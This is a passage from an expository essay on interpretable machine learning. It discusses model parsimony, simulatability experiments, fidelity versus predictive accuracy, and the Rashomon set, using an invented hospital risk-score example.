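A model's size also depends on which inputs its developers start with. Body mass index, or BMI, is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Suppose the invented hospital finds that patients with a BMI of 30 or more are at higher risk. A tree that has BMI as an input can express this with one split. If the records contain only height and weight, the rule becomes

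weight ≥ 30 × height²

The limit is 76.8 kilograms for someone 1.60 metres tall and 108.3 kilograms for someone 1.90 metres tall. Each split in an ordinary tree compares one input with one threshold, so the tree can only approximate this curve with a staircase, and a closer approximation takes more splits. A weighted sum of height and weight does not work either, because it draws a straight boundary. With logarithms as inputs, however, the rule is a weighted sum of two terms:

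log(weight) − 2 × log(height) ≥ log(30)

The same patients satisfy every exact version of the rule. The rule has one part when written in terms of BMI and two when written in logarithms, while a tree that splits on height and weight might need dozens of splits to approximate it. BMI does not make every rule simpler, though. The rule "taller than 1.90 metres" takes one split on height, but in terms of BMI and weight it becomes weight > 3.61 × BMI, which a tree could again only approximate with a staircase of splits.

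BMI counts as one part because someone combined height and weight beforehand and chose to divide weight by the square of height. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (2025) mentions an alternative, the Ponderal index, which divides weight by the cube of height, and traces the preference for the square to an argument about how mass increases as a body grows. Doctors who use a decision tree with one split, on BMI, rely on that argument even though it isn't in the tree.

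Even the number of inputs can be ambiguous. One version of the mushroom data describes each mushroom by 22 properties, such as odour and cap shape, with 126 possible values in total. Many programs turn each value into a separate yes-or-no input, so the same data can have 22 inputs or 126.

Models with the same number of inputs can also differ in how hard they are to use. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) studies financial scoring rules that multiply powers of their inputs, as BMI does. It treats dropping inputs and replacing numbers with yes-or-no conditions as separate simplifications. The invented hospital could use yes-or-no conditions by giving one point each for being 65 or older, taking 30 or more breaths a minute, and being confused. This tally has the same three inputs as the linear risk score, but a nurse can work it out without multiplying.

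### Do people understand smaller models better?

Several experiments support the common assumption that people find explanations with fewer parts easier to use. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 participants. People took longer and were less satisfied when explanations were larger, repeated variables or introduced more new concepts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites work by Ramaswamy and colleagues on explaining image classifiers with lists of concepts. Participants were most accurate when an explanation had at most eight concepts, and the largest group preferred fewer than 16.

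Differences between small models may matter less. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict a neural network's output for wines or mushrooms using weights, a decision tree or a mixture of the two. The simpler explanations had three non-zero weights or a tree two levels deep, and the more complex ones had six weights or three levels. Complexity had no significant effect on participants' accuracy. This doesn't rule out a small effect, and even the larger explanations were far smaller than most models in use.

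*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* tested a different ability. Its 796 participants saw charts for pairs of models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in the real world. The researchers trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, then tested both on New York listings, where the Los Angeles model did worse. The charts showed between 1 and 19 of the most important inputs.

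The number of inputs shown had no detectable effect on whether people chose the better model (estimated effect 0.02, 95 per cent interval −0.03 to 0.06). In earlier experiments with apartment prices, people were better at working out what a model would predict when it had fewer inputs. The two results are compatible, since a person can know what a model will predict without knowing whether the prediction is right.

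The Airbnb result is weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of participants. People who saw random numbers chose correctly 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50.9 to 61.6 per cent for those who saw real explanations, depending on the method. If the explanations barely helped, their length was unlikely to make much difference. The estimate also concerns how many inputs people saw, not how many the models used.

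### Choosing models by human performance

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, selected models by testing them with people instead of measuring their size. They trained hundreds of models on each of several datasets and kept those above a set accuracy. They timed people as they used a decision tree to find its prediction for a list of input values. An algorithm used these times to estimate which untested tree would be fastest to use, and chose the next one to test. After ten rounds, the researchers checked which kinds of tree the search had favoured.

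They compared four measures of tree size: the number of nodes, the number of inputs used, the average length of the path to a prediction, and the average number of different inputs on that path. These can conflict even for small trees. A tree that splits on age four times uses only one input, while a tree that splits once each on age, breathing rate and confusion has fewer nodes but uses three inputs. In simulations, the best tree by one measure sometimes ranked far lower by another.

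No single measure matched human performance on both datasets that people worked with. On the mushroom data, the search settled on trees with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths. On census data, used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, it settled on trees with the fewest inputs. The algorithm had no access to the size measures, so this pattern came from people's response times.

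The participants were machine-learning researchers, who read decision trees more easily than most people do. Also, a search of ten rounds on two datasets cannot establish which measure suits which kind of data. The results suggest that making a model small in some way helps people predict quickly, but that developers cannot know in advance which way.

### Longer rules can be more convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish how easily people can apply a rule from how plausible they find it, meaning how likely they are to accept it. For example, the rule "an animal with a trunk is an elephant" is short and easy to apply. A description that adds large ears, tusks and thick grey skin takes longer to check but gives a much better idea of what an elephant is.

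To test whether people prefer shorter rules, researchers collected 1,002 judgements of 158 pairs of rules from 258 online workers. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that covered about the same number of cases. In one pair, the shorter rule classified a mushroom as edible by its odour alone, while the longer one listed its gill size, stalk surface, number of rings and spore colour. They measured the link between length and plausibility with Kendall's τ, which is positive when people favour longer rules, negative when they favour shorter ones and zero when there is no link.

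| Subject of the rules | Judgements | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of life in cities | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 160 | −0.01 |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 |

People preferred longer rules about cities and mushrooms but showed no significant preference for the other two subjects. Some may have misread the "and" in the rules. In everyday English, "friends and colleagues" can include friends who are not colleagues, so a reader might think an extra condition makes a rule cover more cases. The researchers repeated the experiment with new participants, who first had to pass questions testing whether they understood "and" to mean that every condition must hold. The preference disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) but remained for mushrooms (τ = 0.28). Far more people failed the entry quiz in this version, so the participants in the two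 experiments may also have differed in other ways.

People can also prefer a longer rule for a bad reason. In the film data, the rule that English-language films get bad ratings was right for 52 per cent of the 995 films it covered. Adding the condition that the film came out in 2010 raised this to 53 per cent, but the longer rule covered only 55 films. When participants saw such figures, they tended to favour the rule with the higher percentage, and the number of films it covered had no significant effect. Extra conditions often make a rule fit its data slightly better while leaving fewer cases to support it, so this tendency could make people trust longer rules too much.

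The workers were not experts in any of these subjects, but some experts also dislike very short rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Kononenko, in which doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that gave a weight to every attribute. In another study they cite, by Allahyari and Lavesson, 100 students found larger models more comprehensible for labour, which they were expected to know about, but preferred smaller models for contact lenses, which they were not.

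### Parsimony as a proxy

The number of parts in a model is a proxy for how quickly people can read and apply it. Having few parts is good evidence that a model will be quick to use if the models being compared belong to the same family, use the same inputs and differ a lot in size. A tree with two splits will almost always be easier to use than one with two hundred. The evidence is much weaker when comparing three weights with six, or a tree with a weighted sum. Having few parts also does not show that users will accept the model or that it is any good. For example, a rule that gives every patient a risk of 28 per cent has only one part, but it is useless for deciding whom to treat first.

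Proxies become less reliable when people optimise for them. Suppose the invented hospital's developers had to reduce the number of weights in their risk score, which has three. They could define a new input, z, as 0.3 × age + breathing rate + 10 × confusion, and write

risk = −10 + z

The score now has one input with a weight of 1 and gives every patient the same prediction as before. A program that counts weights would rate it as three times simpler, but a doctor would still have to work out z and would find it harder to see what age contributes. BMI also combines height and weight into one number, but doctors already know what it means.

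A change in presentation can make a model easier to read without changing its number of parts. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025), participants saw the same kind of medical output in three formats and rated it significantly more interpretable when the researchers had simplified its presentation.

Developers who use a count as a target therefore need to check it against people's performance. *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms* suggests asking people in a survey for the largest rule set they would be willing to use. Lage and colleagues found in a pilot that anonymous online workers varied too much for their method to be affordable, and recommend running such studies with the people who will use the model.

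## Simulatability, or whether a person can work out the prediction

Simulatability, or how readily a person can work out a model's output, reflects ease of use more directly than the number of parts in the model does. Lipton admits that the "reasonable" time in his definition is subjective, but he thinks human capacity is so limited that sensible cut-offs could differ by only several orders of magnitude. Sankaran points out that simulatability does not cover whether the predictions are accurate and does not by itself measure the effort of working them out. Several experiments have since measured that effort.

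### The whole model and the single prediction

Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the computation needed for one prediction. The difference is clearest in decision trees. A full tree with ten levels of splits has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, leaves, but a prediction for one patient takes only ten comparisons, one per level. An eleventh level would double the number of leaves and add one comparison.

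In a linear model, the model's size and the number of steps needed for a prediction grow together. A model with k inputs has k + 1 numbers, and a prediction takes about k multiplications and k additions. A linear model with ten inputs has only 11 numbers, compared with 1,023 splits in the ten-level tree, but a prediction takes about twice as many steps.

Which subtype matters depends on the task. A nurse with one patient needs to follow only that patient's path through the tree, but a committee that wants to know which patients would get a prediction above 50 per cent may have to check all 1,024 leaves.

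The invented hospital's network with two layers of 100 units does badly on both. One prediction takes 10,400 multiplications and as many additions. Rawshan and colleagues allow two seconds for each mental calculation in their computer simulation of people reading explanations. At that pace, a person would need more than eleven hours to work out the network's prediction for one patient, and about twelve seconds to work out the linear risk score.

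### Calculating, anticipating and predicting a change

People can estimate a prediction without calculating it in full. For patient A, who is 70 and takes 32 breaths a minute, a doctor could calculate the linear score of 43 per cent exactly, or could notice that both numbers are high and expect a high risk. They may also be able to predict how the output would change if an input changed. If patient A's breathing slowed to 25 breaths a minute, the linear score would fall by seven points, and the doctor could tell this without knowing the patient's age. With the two-split tree, the doctor would have to trace the path again to find that the risk drops from 45 to 30 per cent.

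Researchers distinguish forward simulation, which is predicting a model's output from an input, from counterfactual simulation, which is predicting how a change to the input affects the output. An explanation can help with one more than the other. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected over 2,100 responses from people who predicted models' outputs. LIME, a method that explains a single prediction with a small linear model, helped with both tasks on tabular data. Comparisons with prototypes, or typical cases, helped with counterfactual simulation on both tabular data and text.

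Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while they predicted a network's output from a set of weights or a decision tree. Some students using weights did rough multiplication and addition, skipping the terms that looked small. Others ignored the size of the weights and checked only whether each input was high or low and whether it raised or lowered the output. Students using a tree traced the path from the top. When the explanation was hidden, they tried to recall it, and some remembered the wrong threshold.

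The same differences appeared in the researchers' larger experiment on wines and mushrooms, in which people made predictions both with the explanation in view and from memory. When the tree was hidden, accuracy fell from 78.7 to 63.9 per cent for mushrooms and from 74.8 to 63.9 per cent for wines. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. Neither format was better overall. People were more accurate with trees for mushrooms when the explanation was in view (78.7 against 65.6 per cent), but more accurate with weights for wines when they worked from memory (72.3 against 63.9 per cent). The researchers suggest that this is partly because the inputs' effects are closer to linear in the wine data.

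The counterfactual task was harder. Participants had to find a change to one input that would flip the network's prediction, and for wines they succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time with weights and 26.8 per cent with trees. The general public would probably do worse, since another 300 people had failed a short comprehension test and did not take part.

### Counting operations

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) looked for a measure of work that would apply to any kind of model, and counted the operations a computer performs to produce one prediction. In their example tree, each split takes three operations (looking up the node, checking whether it is a leaf, and comparing the input with the threshold), and the leaf takes two. An input that reaches a leaf after five splits therefore takes 17 operations, and one that reaches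 a leaf after ten splits takes 32.

They then asked 1,000 people to run three models by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with only three units per layer. The inputs had names like a and b, so participants couldn't use outside knowledge. For the regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet listing every multiplication and addition. They then had to say what the model would predict if one input changed slightly, without blanks for the new calculation. Every answer was yes or no. The researchers analysed the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

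| Model | Correct on the given input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Expected from guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The order matches the usual opinion of these models, but the gap between the regression and the network on the given input was not statistically significant. The gap appeared when the input changed, and people then did no better with the network than by guessing.

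The scores are low for a task that needed only arithmetic. If everyone who could not complete the regression worksheet guessed, half of them would have been right by luck, so a score of 64 per cent would mean that only about 27 per cent of participants worked out the answer. The same correction gives 54 per cent for the tree. Slack and colleagues think some participants may not have understood what they had to do on the worksheets. Evidently, many members of the public can fail to work out the prediction of a model that people call interpretable, even with the steps laid out.

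People took longer as the number of operations rose. Their accuracy clearly fell with more operations on trees, but showed no clear trend within regressions or within networks, where the number of operations varied less. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which required more than about 100 operations. Since no tree or regression in the experiment required that many, the cause could be the number of operations or something else about networks. The count also weighs all operations equally, although most people find multiplying −2.42 by −85 much harder than comparing 32 with 30.

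### Which kind of complexity costs time

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested only rule sets and varied their complexity in three ways. Some had more or longer lines, some defined more new concepts, and some repeated the same conditions more often. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, again so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants had to recommend a food or drug, check a recommendation, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was correct.

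The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the 367 who got enough practice questions right and took no more than five minutes on any question. The table shows how many more seconds people who answered correctly took with each addition.

| Addition to the rule set | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
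| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings, length in only one, and repetition in neither. A new concept was a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules. The invented hospital might define "frail" as "over 80, or over 65 and confused", and then use "frail" in several rules. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination each time, although Lage and colleagues had expected the names to save time. The names made individual lines shorter, but readers had extra lines to process and had to look up what each name meant. Names that readers already know, as doctors know BMI, might not slow them down, but the experiment used only unfamiliar ones.

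None of these additions significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why the extra difficulty made people take longer instead. The type of question did affect accuracy, with people making more mistakes on questions about changes than on plain simulation. A hospital that wants its staff to reason about changes should test that task separately.

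### The same predictions with and without the formula

These experiments measured whether people can work out a prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, also measured what people then do with it. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model:

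price = 1,000 × square feet + 350,000 × bathrooms − 260,000

Some participants saw this version, and others saw one that kept the same three numbers and added weights for six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. For each version, half the participants saw the weights and half saw only the prediction. Everybody saw all eight facts about each apartment. On ordinary apartments the two versions gave the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

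The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model. After ten practice apartments, those with a model evaluated twelve new apartments. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves.

People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's prediction. The difference from the other three groups was about twelve times its standard error, and a difference of more than about twice the standard error is unlikely to be due to chance. People who saw the formula with eight weights guessed worse than the other three groups, by about eight standard errors. They also did worst at estimating prices, according to an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance.

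The study also tested whether people would follow the model when they should. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model estimated prices more accurately than those without one, but would have done better still by copying its predictions. Those who saw the two-input formula gave estimates no closer to the model's predictions than those who saw the eight-input model as a black box (p = 0.5), though they rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale.

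The last two apartments were used to test whether people would notice a bad prediction. One was an invented apartment with 726 square feet, one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula prices it at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who did not (p = 0.003). The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the two-input model overpriced by $541,000. For this apartment, seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people moved from the prediction, and people without any model gave better estimates than people with one.

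A second experiment, with 750 participants, divided the prices by ten to match ordinary American housing. The results were almost the same, so unfamiliarity with New York prices does not explain them.

### Guessing first, and a warning

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model. They then saw a model's predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers calculated the weight of advice, which is the size of a person's revision divided by the distance between the first guess and the model's prediction. Someone who guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two-input formula and the eight-input black box. It also didn't matter whether the researchers described the black box as a model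 or as a human expert.

When people had guessed first, however, those who saw the weights were no longer worse at correcting the two inflated price predictions than those who did not.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had two possible explanations. The display of weights might have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, or people might have anchored, staying too close to a number they already had in mind. In the first two experiments they had just guessed what the model would predict, so those who could simulate it well had already written down an inflated price. There was a hint of this in a pilot for the third experiment, where people who had already seen the two-input formula at work made first guesses for new apartments that were closer to the model's predictions, before seeing those predictions. They may have begun to price apartments the way the model did.

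In the fourth experiment, the 800 participants were not asked to guess the model's prediction. Half of them also saw a red message when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated prices. This supports the distraction explanation, because participants no longer had their own guess of the model's price to anchor on. With the message, people moved further from the inflated prices, and seeing the weights had no significant effect.

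All four experiments used members of the public, one linear model and one task. Estate agents would probably not need a message to notice that three bathrooms is unusual for a one-bedroom apartment. Still, the participants with the two-input formula had a model about as easy to simulate as anyone could build, and although they were better at predicting its output, they were no better at judging it.

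### Predicting without knowing the rule

People can sometimes predict a model's output without being able to say how it works. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would sort jagged curves into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a coloured band showed where to look. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted 20 test curves without it.

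When the band was in exactly the right place, participants averaged 69 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. Of the 51 people in this group, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly. Only 12 of those 23 described the rule, while nine described a different pattern and two reported none. Baer and colleagues caution that such shapes are hard to put into words, so some of the others may have known more than they wrote.

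People's sense of how well they understood the AI was also unreliable. In the group whose band overlapped the right stretch by only 55 per cent, participants averaged 52.5 per cent accuracy, close to guessing, yet 37 per cent of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

### From simulation to oversight

Many arguments for simple models assume that people who can work out a model's predictions can also oversee it. This is true for some kinds of oversight. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence attorney whose client received a high risk score. The attorney may want to check that the court calculated the score correctly, and to argue about how much it would change if one fact about the client were different. In the invented hospital, a nurse who works out 43 per cent for patient A when the screen shows 53 has good reason to suspect that someone wrongly recorded the patient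 as confused.

A person who can calculate a prediction correctly may not notice that it is wrong. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that the formula gives $1,516,000 for the apartment with three bathrooms. To see that this price is too high, a person has to know something about apartments that the formula leaves out, and think of it at the right moment.

The formula did help the researchers themselves find the model's faults. They saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they designed the apartment with three bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. They were looking for faults and had no prices to estimate. Caruana and colleagues were in a similar position when they found the asthma pattern in their pneumonia model. A simulatable model may therefore be more useful to people who inspect it before anyone relies on it than to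 people who use it on one case after another.

The gap in the apartment experiments might be due to a bad display, in which case a better one would close it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking users for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until users ask for them. Presentation can matter. In a study with 25 participants, *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested plots for a relative of the GAM in which an input's curve can differ between groups of cases. After standard instructions, participants answered 83.2 per cent of the warm-up questions correctly.

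But the two changes that worked in the apartment experiments only removed a disadvantage of seeing the formula. When people guessed first or got an on-screen warning, those who saw the formula corrected bad predictions about as well as those who did not. A hospital could add either feature to a black box and, on this evidence, expect the same benefit. The warning also requires a way to detect unusual cases. The researchers chose those cases themselves in the experiment, and they propose training a second model to find them in practice.

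Giving people more information can also make them less accurate when it argues for a wrong answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied raters who labelled items with an AI's assistance. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgements had less than half the odds of labelling an item correctly that unassisted raters had. That difference would take someone from 70 per cent correct to about 52. When raters saw only the overall judgement, or material without any judgement, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant. This result bears only indirectly on simple models, because a list of weights is different from a persuasive argument.

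A better test of the reply would give people time to search a visible formula for faults before using it. It could then compare how many bad predictions they catch with how many are caught by people who spent the same amount of time trying inputs on a black box. None of the four apartment experiments made that comparison.

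## Accuracy about the world and accuracy about the model

People who use a model to learn about a disease can be misled if the model is wrong about the patients or if a description of the model is inaccurate. Murdoch and colleagues name a standard for each problem. Predictive accuracy is how well the model approximates the relationships in the data. Developers usually measure it on held-out cases. Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures the relationships the model has learned.

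### One kind of accuracy without the other

Very slow and very fast breathing are both dangerous. The invented hospital's linear risk score cannot reflect this, because it adds one point for every breath per minute. Patient B, who is 40 and takes 18 breaths a minute, gets a risk of 20 per cent. If B's breathing slowed to six breaths a minute, the score would fall to 8 per cent, although B would need urgent help. A doctor can describe this formula accurately and still learn something false about pneumonia from it, because the formula is wrong about patients who breathe slowly.

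Now suppose the hospital's neural network does give a high risk at both extremes of breathing rate and predicts well on held-out patients. Someone writes a leaflet telling staff that the network's risk estimate always rises with breathing rate. The leaflet has low descriptive accuracy, even though the network has high predictive accuracy. A nurse who trusted the leaflet would think the network had failed when it flagged a patient who was breathing very slowly.

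Average accuracy can hide the first kind of error. If only 20 of the hospital's 10,000 patients breathe very slowly, a model could misclassify all of them and lose 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Murdoch and colleagues therefore want developers to check how errors are distributed, for example whether they are much more common in one class of cases. They think interpretations of a fairly inaccurate model can still be useful, but that people should check them against outside evidence, such as a new experiment.

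### What a fidelity score measures

A simple measure of descriptive accuracy is fidelity, the share of cases on which a description and the model agree. Let f(x) be 1 if the model flags a patient as high-risk and 0 if it does not, and let g(x) be the answer that the description implies. For n patients,

fidelity = (1/n) Σ I(g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ))

where I equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The true outcome y does not appear in the formula, so a description can have perfect fidelity to a terrible model.

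A description can predict better than the model it describes. Suppose the network is right about 85 per cent of patients and the description agrees with it on 95 per cent. Because every answer is yes or no, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The description's accuracy is therefore between 80 and 90 per cent. It reaches 90 only if the network is wrong in every case where they disagree.

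High fidelity can also be easy to achieve. If the network flags only 5 per cent of patients, the description "it never flags anyone" has a fidelity of 95 per cent. A fidelity score means little without the score of such a trivial description for comparison.

Even a description that beats this baseline can give the wrong reasons. Imagine a network that flags every patient who takes 30 or more breaths a minute. The hospital's nurses give oxygen to nearly everyone who breathes that fast, so an analyst describes the network as flagging the patients on oxygen. The analyst checks this on 1,000 invented patients:

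| | On oxygen | Not on oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| 30 breaths or more (network flags) | 280 | 30 |
| Fewer than 30 breaths (network does not flag) | 20 | 670 |

The description and the network agree on 950 of the 1,000 patients (280 + 670), a fidelity of 95 per cent. But the network does not take oxygen as an input. If the nurses began giving oxygen to everyone on arrival and breathing rates stayed the same, the description would imply that the network flags all 1,000 patients. The network would still flag the same 310, so fidelity would fall to 31 per cent.

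This example has the same structure as Rudin's case of an explanation that uses race to reproduce predictions based on age and criminal history. She proposes calling such descriptions "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Either term would suit the oxygen rule, which is a fairly good summary of whom the network flags but a false account of why. To tell a summary from an explanation, the analyst needs patients who have one possible reason for being flagged but not another, such as those who breathe fast but are not on oxygen. Ordinary test data may contain very few of them.

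### Is accuracy part of interpretability?

Räz leaves a model's fit to the world out of his account, although he counts accuracy as a dimension of understanding in general. He argues that people need to understand the model itself whether or not it fits the world. They have to know what a model predicts before they can work out why it behaves as it does or challenge its prediction.

On Räz's view, the linear risk score is highly interpretable even though it is wrong about slow breathing. Anyone who accepts this view can therefore no longer use "interpretable" as a recommendation. That consequence is reasonable, because the formula's clarity lets a doctor notice the fault.

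Murdoch and colleagues require predictive accuracy because they want knowledge about the subject of the data. If a model approximates pneumonia poorly, whatever people extract from it is unlikely to be true of the disease. Accuracy is a convincing requirement for knowledge about pneumonia, but it would be an odd condition for understanding the model. If a new strain affected young and old alike, the risk score would predict worse, but people would understand its formula just as well.

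Murdoch and colleagues can accept this because their framework assesses interpretations relative to a purpose. They note that descriptive accuracy can matter more than predictive accuracy when people audit a model for fairness. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether its network treats men and women differently needs an accurate account of the network, even if the network predicts badly.

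Good predictions are not enough for knowledge about the world either, as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records showed. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, discuss the philosopher Emily Sullivan's view that a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon limits what scientists can learn from it, while complexity by itself does not. In her view, a simple formula can lack such evidence too.

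It is best to treat descriptive accuracy as part of interpretability, because people who believe a false account of a model do not understand it. Predictive accuracy is a separate merit, which people also need if they want to learn about the world. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines accuracy as how often predictions are correct, regardless of how the model reaches them, and faithfulness as how well an explanation represents what the model computes. Separating descriptive from predictive accuracy also keeps the debate about trade-offs clear. If predictive accuracy were part of interpretability, asking whether interpretability reduces accuracy would partly mean comparing accuracy with itself.

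### Does simplicity cost accuracy?

Limiting a model to simpler forms cannot improve the best fit it can achieve on the training data. For example, the trees with at most 20 splits include all the trees with at most two, so the best of the larger family fits the training data at least as well as the best of the smaller one. But the larger tree may predict worse on new patients, because it may have fitted quirks of the old records. Whether a simpler model predicts worse therefore depends on the problem.

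Murdoch and colleagues describe the conflict as common. They expect simple models to do well when the underlying relationship is fairly simple, and to lose accuracy on complex data such as images. Rudin calls the idea of a *necessary* trade-off a myth. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of ages and past offences, where she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well.

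One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules that the CORELS program learned from Florida records. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which has more than 130 factors. This shows that the extra factors added little accuracy. The comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, but Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending no better than interpretable ones.

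Rudin also argues that interpretability can raise accuracy. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, a benefit that a comparison on a fixed dataset does not measure. The most accurate models were sparse.

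According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, the statistician David Hand found that simple models often achieved more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones across a standard collection of datasets. This supports trying simple models first, but choosing one may still mean giving up a few per cent of predictive power, which a lender might accept more readily than a hospital would.

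The evidence is more mixed outside such tables. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition. She describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with typical parts from training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. These networks are about as accurate as the ones they are based on. People can read the comparisons, but a deep network still calculates how similar the parts are. Doboszewski and Elder report that some researchers in physics expect a general trade-off with neural networks, while others have found cases without one.

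### The Rashomon set

Rudin has a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. In Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name for a common situation in machine learning, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model in a family F whose loss L is within a small margin θ of the best:

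R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }

If the invented hospital's best model misclassifies 12 per cent of the training patients and θ is five percentage points, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 17 per cent.

Rudin reasons that a finite dataset often cannot single out one best model, so the Rashomon set is often large. A large and varied set probably contains some functions that simpler functions can approximate well. Those simpler functions may also belong to the set, and some of them may be interpretable.

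Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, work out when this holds. They start with a complex family of models that contains a simple one, as linear models with any weights contain scoring systems with a few whole-number weights. Suppose at least one simple model comes within γ of the lowest error that any complex model could achieve on new cases. Then, with probability of at least 1 − ε,

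training error of the best simple model ≤ true error of the best complex model + γ + b√(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training cases and b is the largest possible loss on one case. With 10,000 patients, b = 1 and ε = 0.01, the last term is about 1.5 percentage points. A small family is also less prone to overfitting, so its training error is a better estimate of its error on new patients.

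The hospital cannot check the main assumption, because it concerns errors on all possible patients. Semenova and colleagues show how the size of the Rashomon set matters by imagining that the simple family is drawn at random from 100,000 complex models, though they admit that nobody would choose one this way. If 1 per cent of the complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99 per cent probability. If only 0.1 per cent are good, the sample needs 5,156 models.

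Their more realistic condition is that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that small changes in a model cause only small changes in its loss. Mathematicians have proved that some families of models can approximate others this closely. But the approximation may require many parts. For example, a tree that splits on height and weight needs many splits to approximate the rule for BMI. A tree could therefore satisfy the condition and still be too large for anyone to read.

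Semenova and colleagues tested the idea on 38 classification datasets. Using a margin of five percentage points, they estimated the share of good models among decision trees seven levels deep. They then compared this share with the performance of five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to large collections of trees. Where the share was relatively large, the algorithms performed within about five percentage points of each other and did nearly as well on new data as in training. Even these shares were only about 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ per cent, because there are so many possible trees.

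The converse did not always hold. When the share was small, the algorithms sometimes performed alike and sometimes very differently. Similar results from several standard algorithms are therefore a hint that it is worth searching for a simpler model, and checking for them takes little effort. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives another reason to search, arguing that developers who suspect noise in their data should expect simpler models to do well, even if they do not know how much noise there is. In its tests on 19 datasets, the share of good models fell as the trees or linear models became more complex.

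None of this guarantees that a particular problem has an accurate interpretable model. The Rashomon set may be small, or its simple members may be hard to find, since searching for the best sparse model can take a great deal of computation. In the random-sample result, "simpler" means only that a model comes from a smaller family, and such a model may not be easier for a nurse to use. A margin of five percentage points would allow 500 more errors among 10,000 patients. Models in the set can also disagree about individual patients. Rudin, Chen and colleagues include the task of describing the Rashomon set in their list of ten open challenges for the field.

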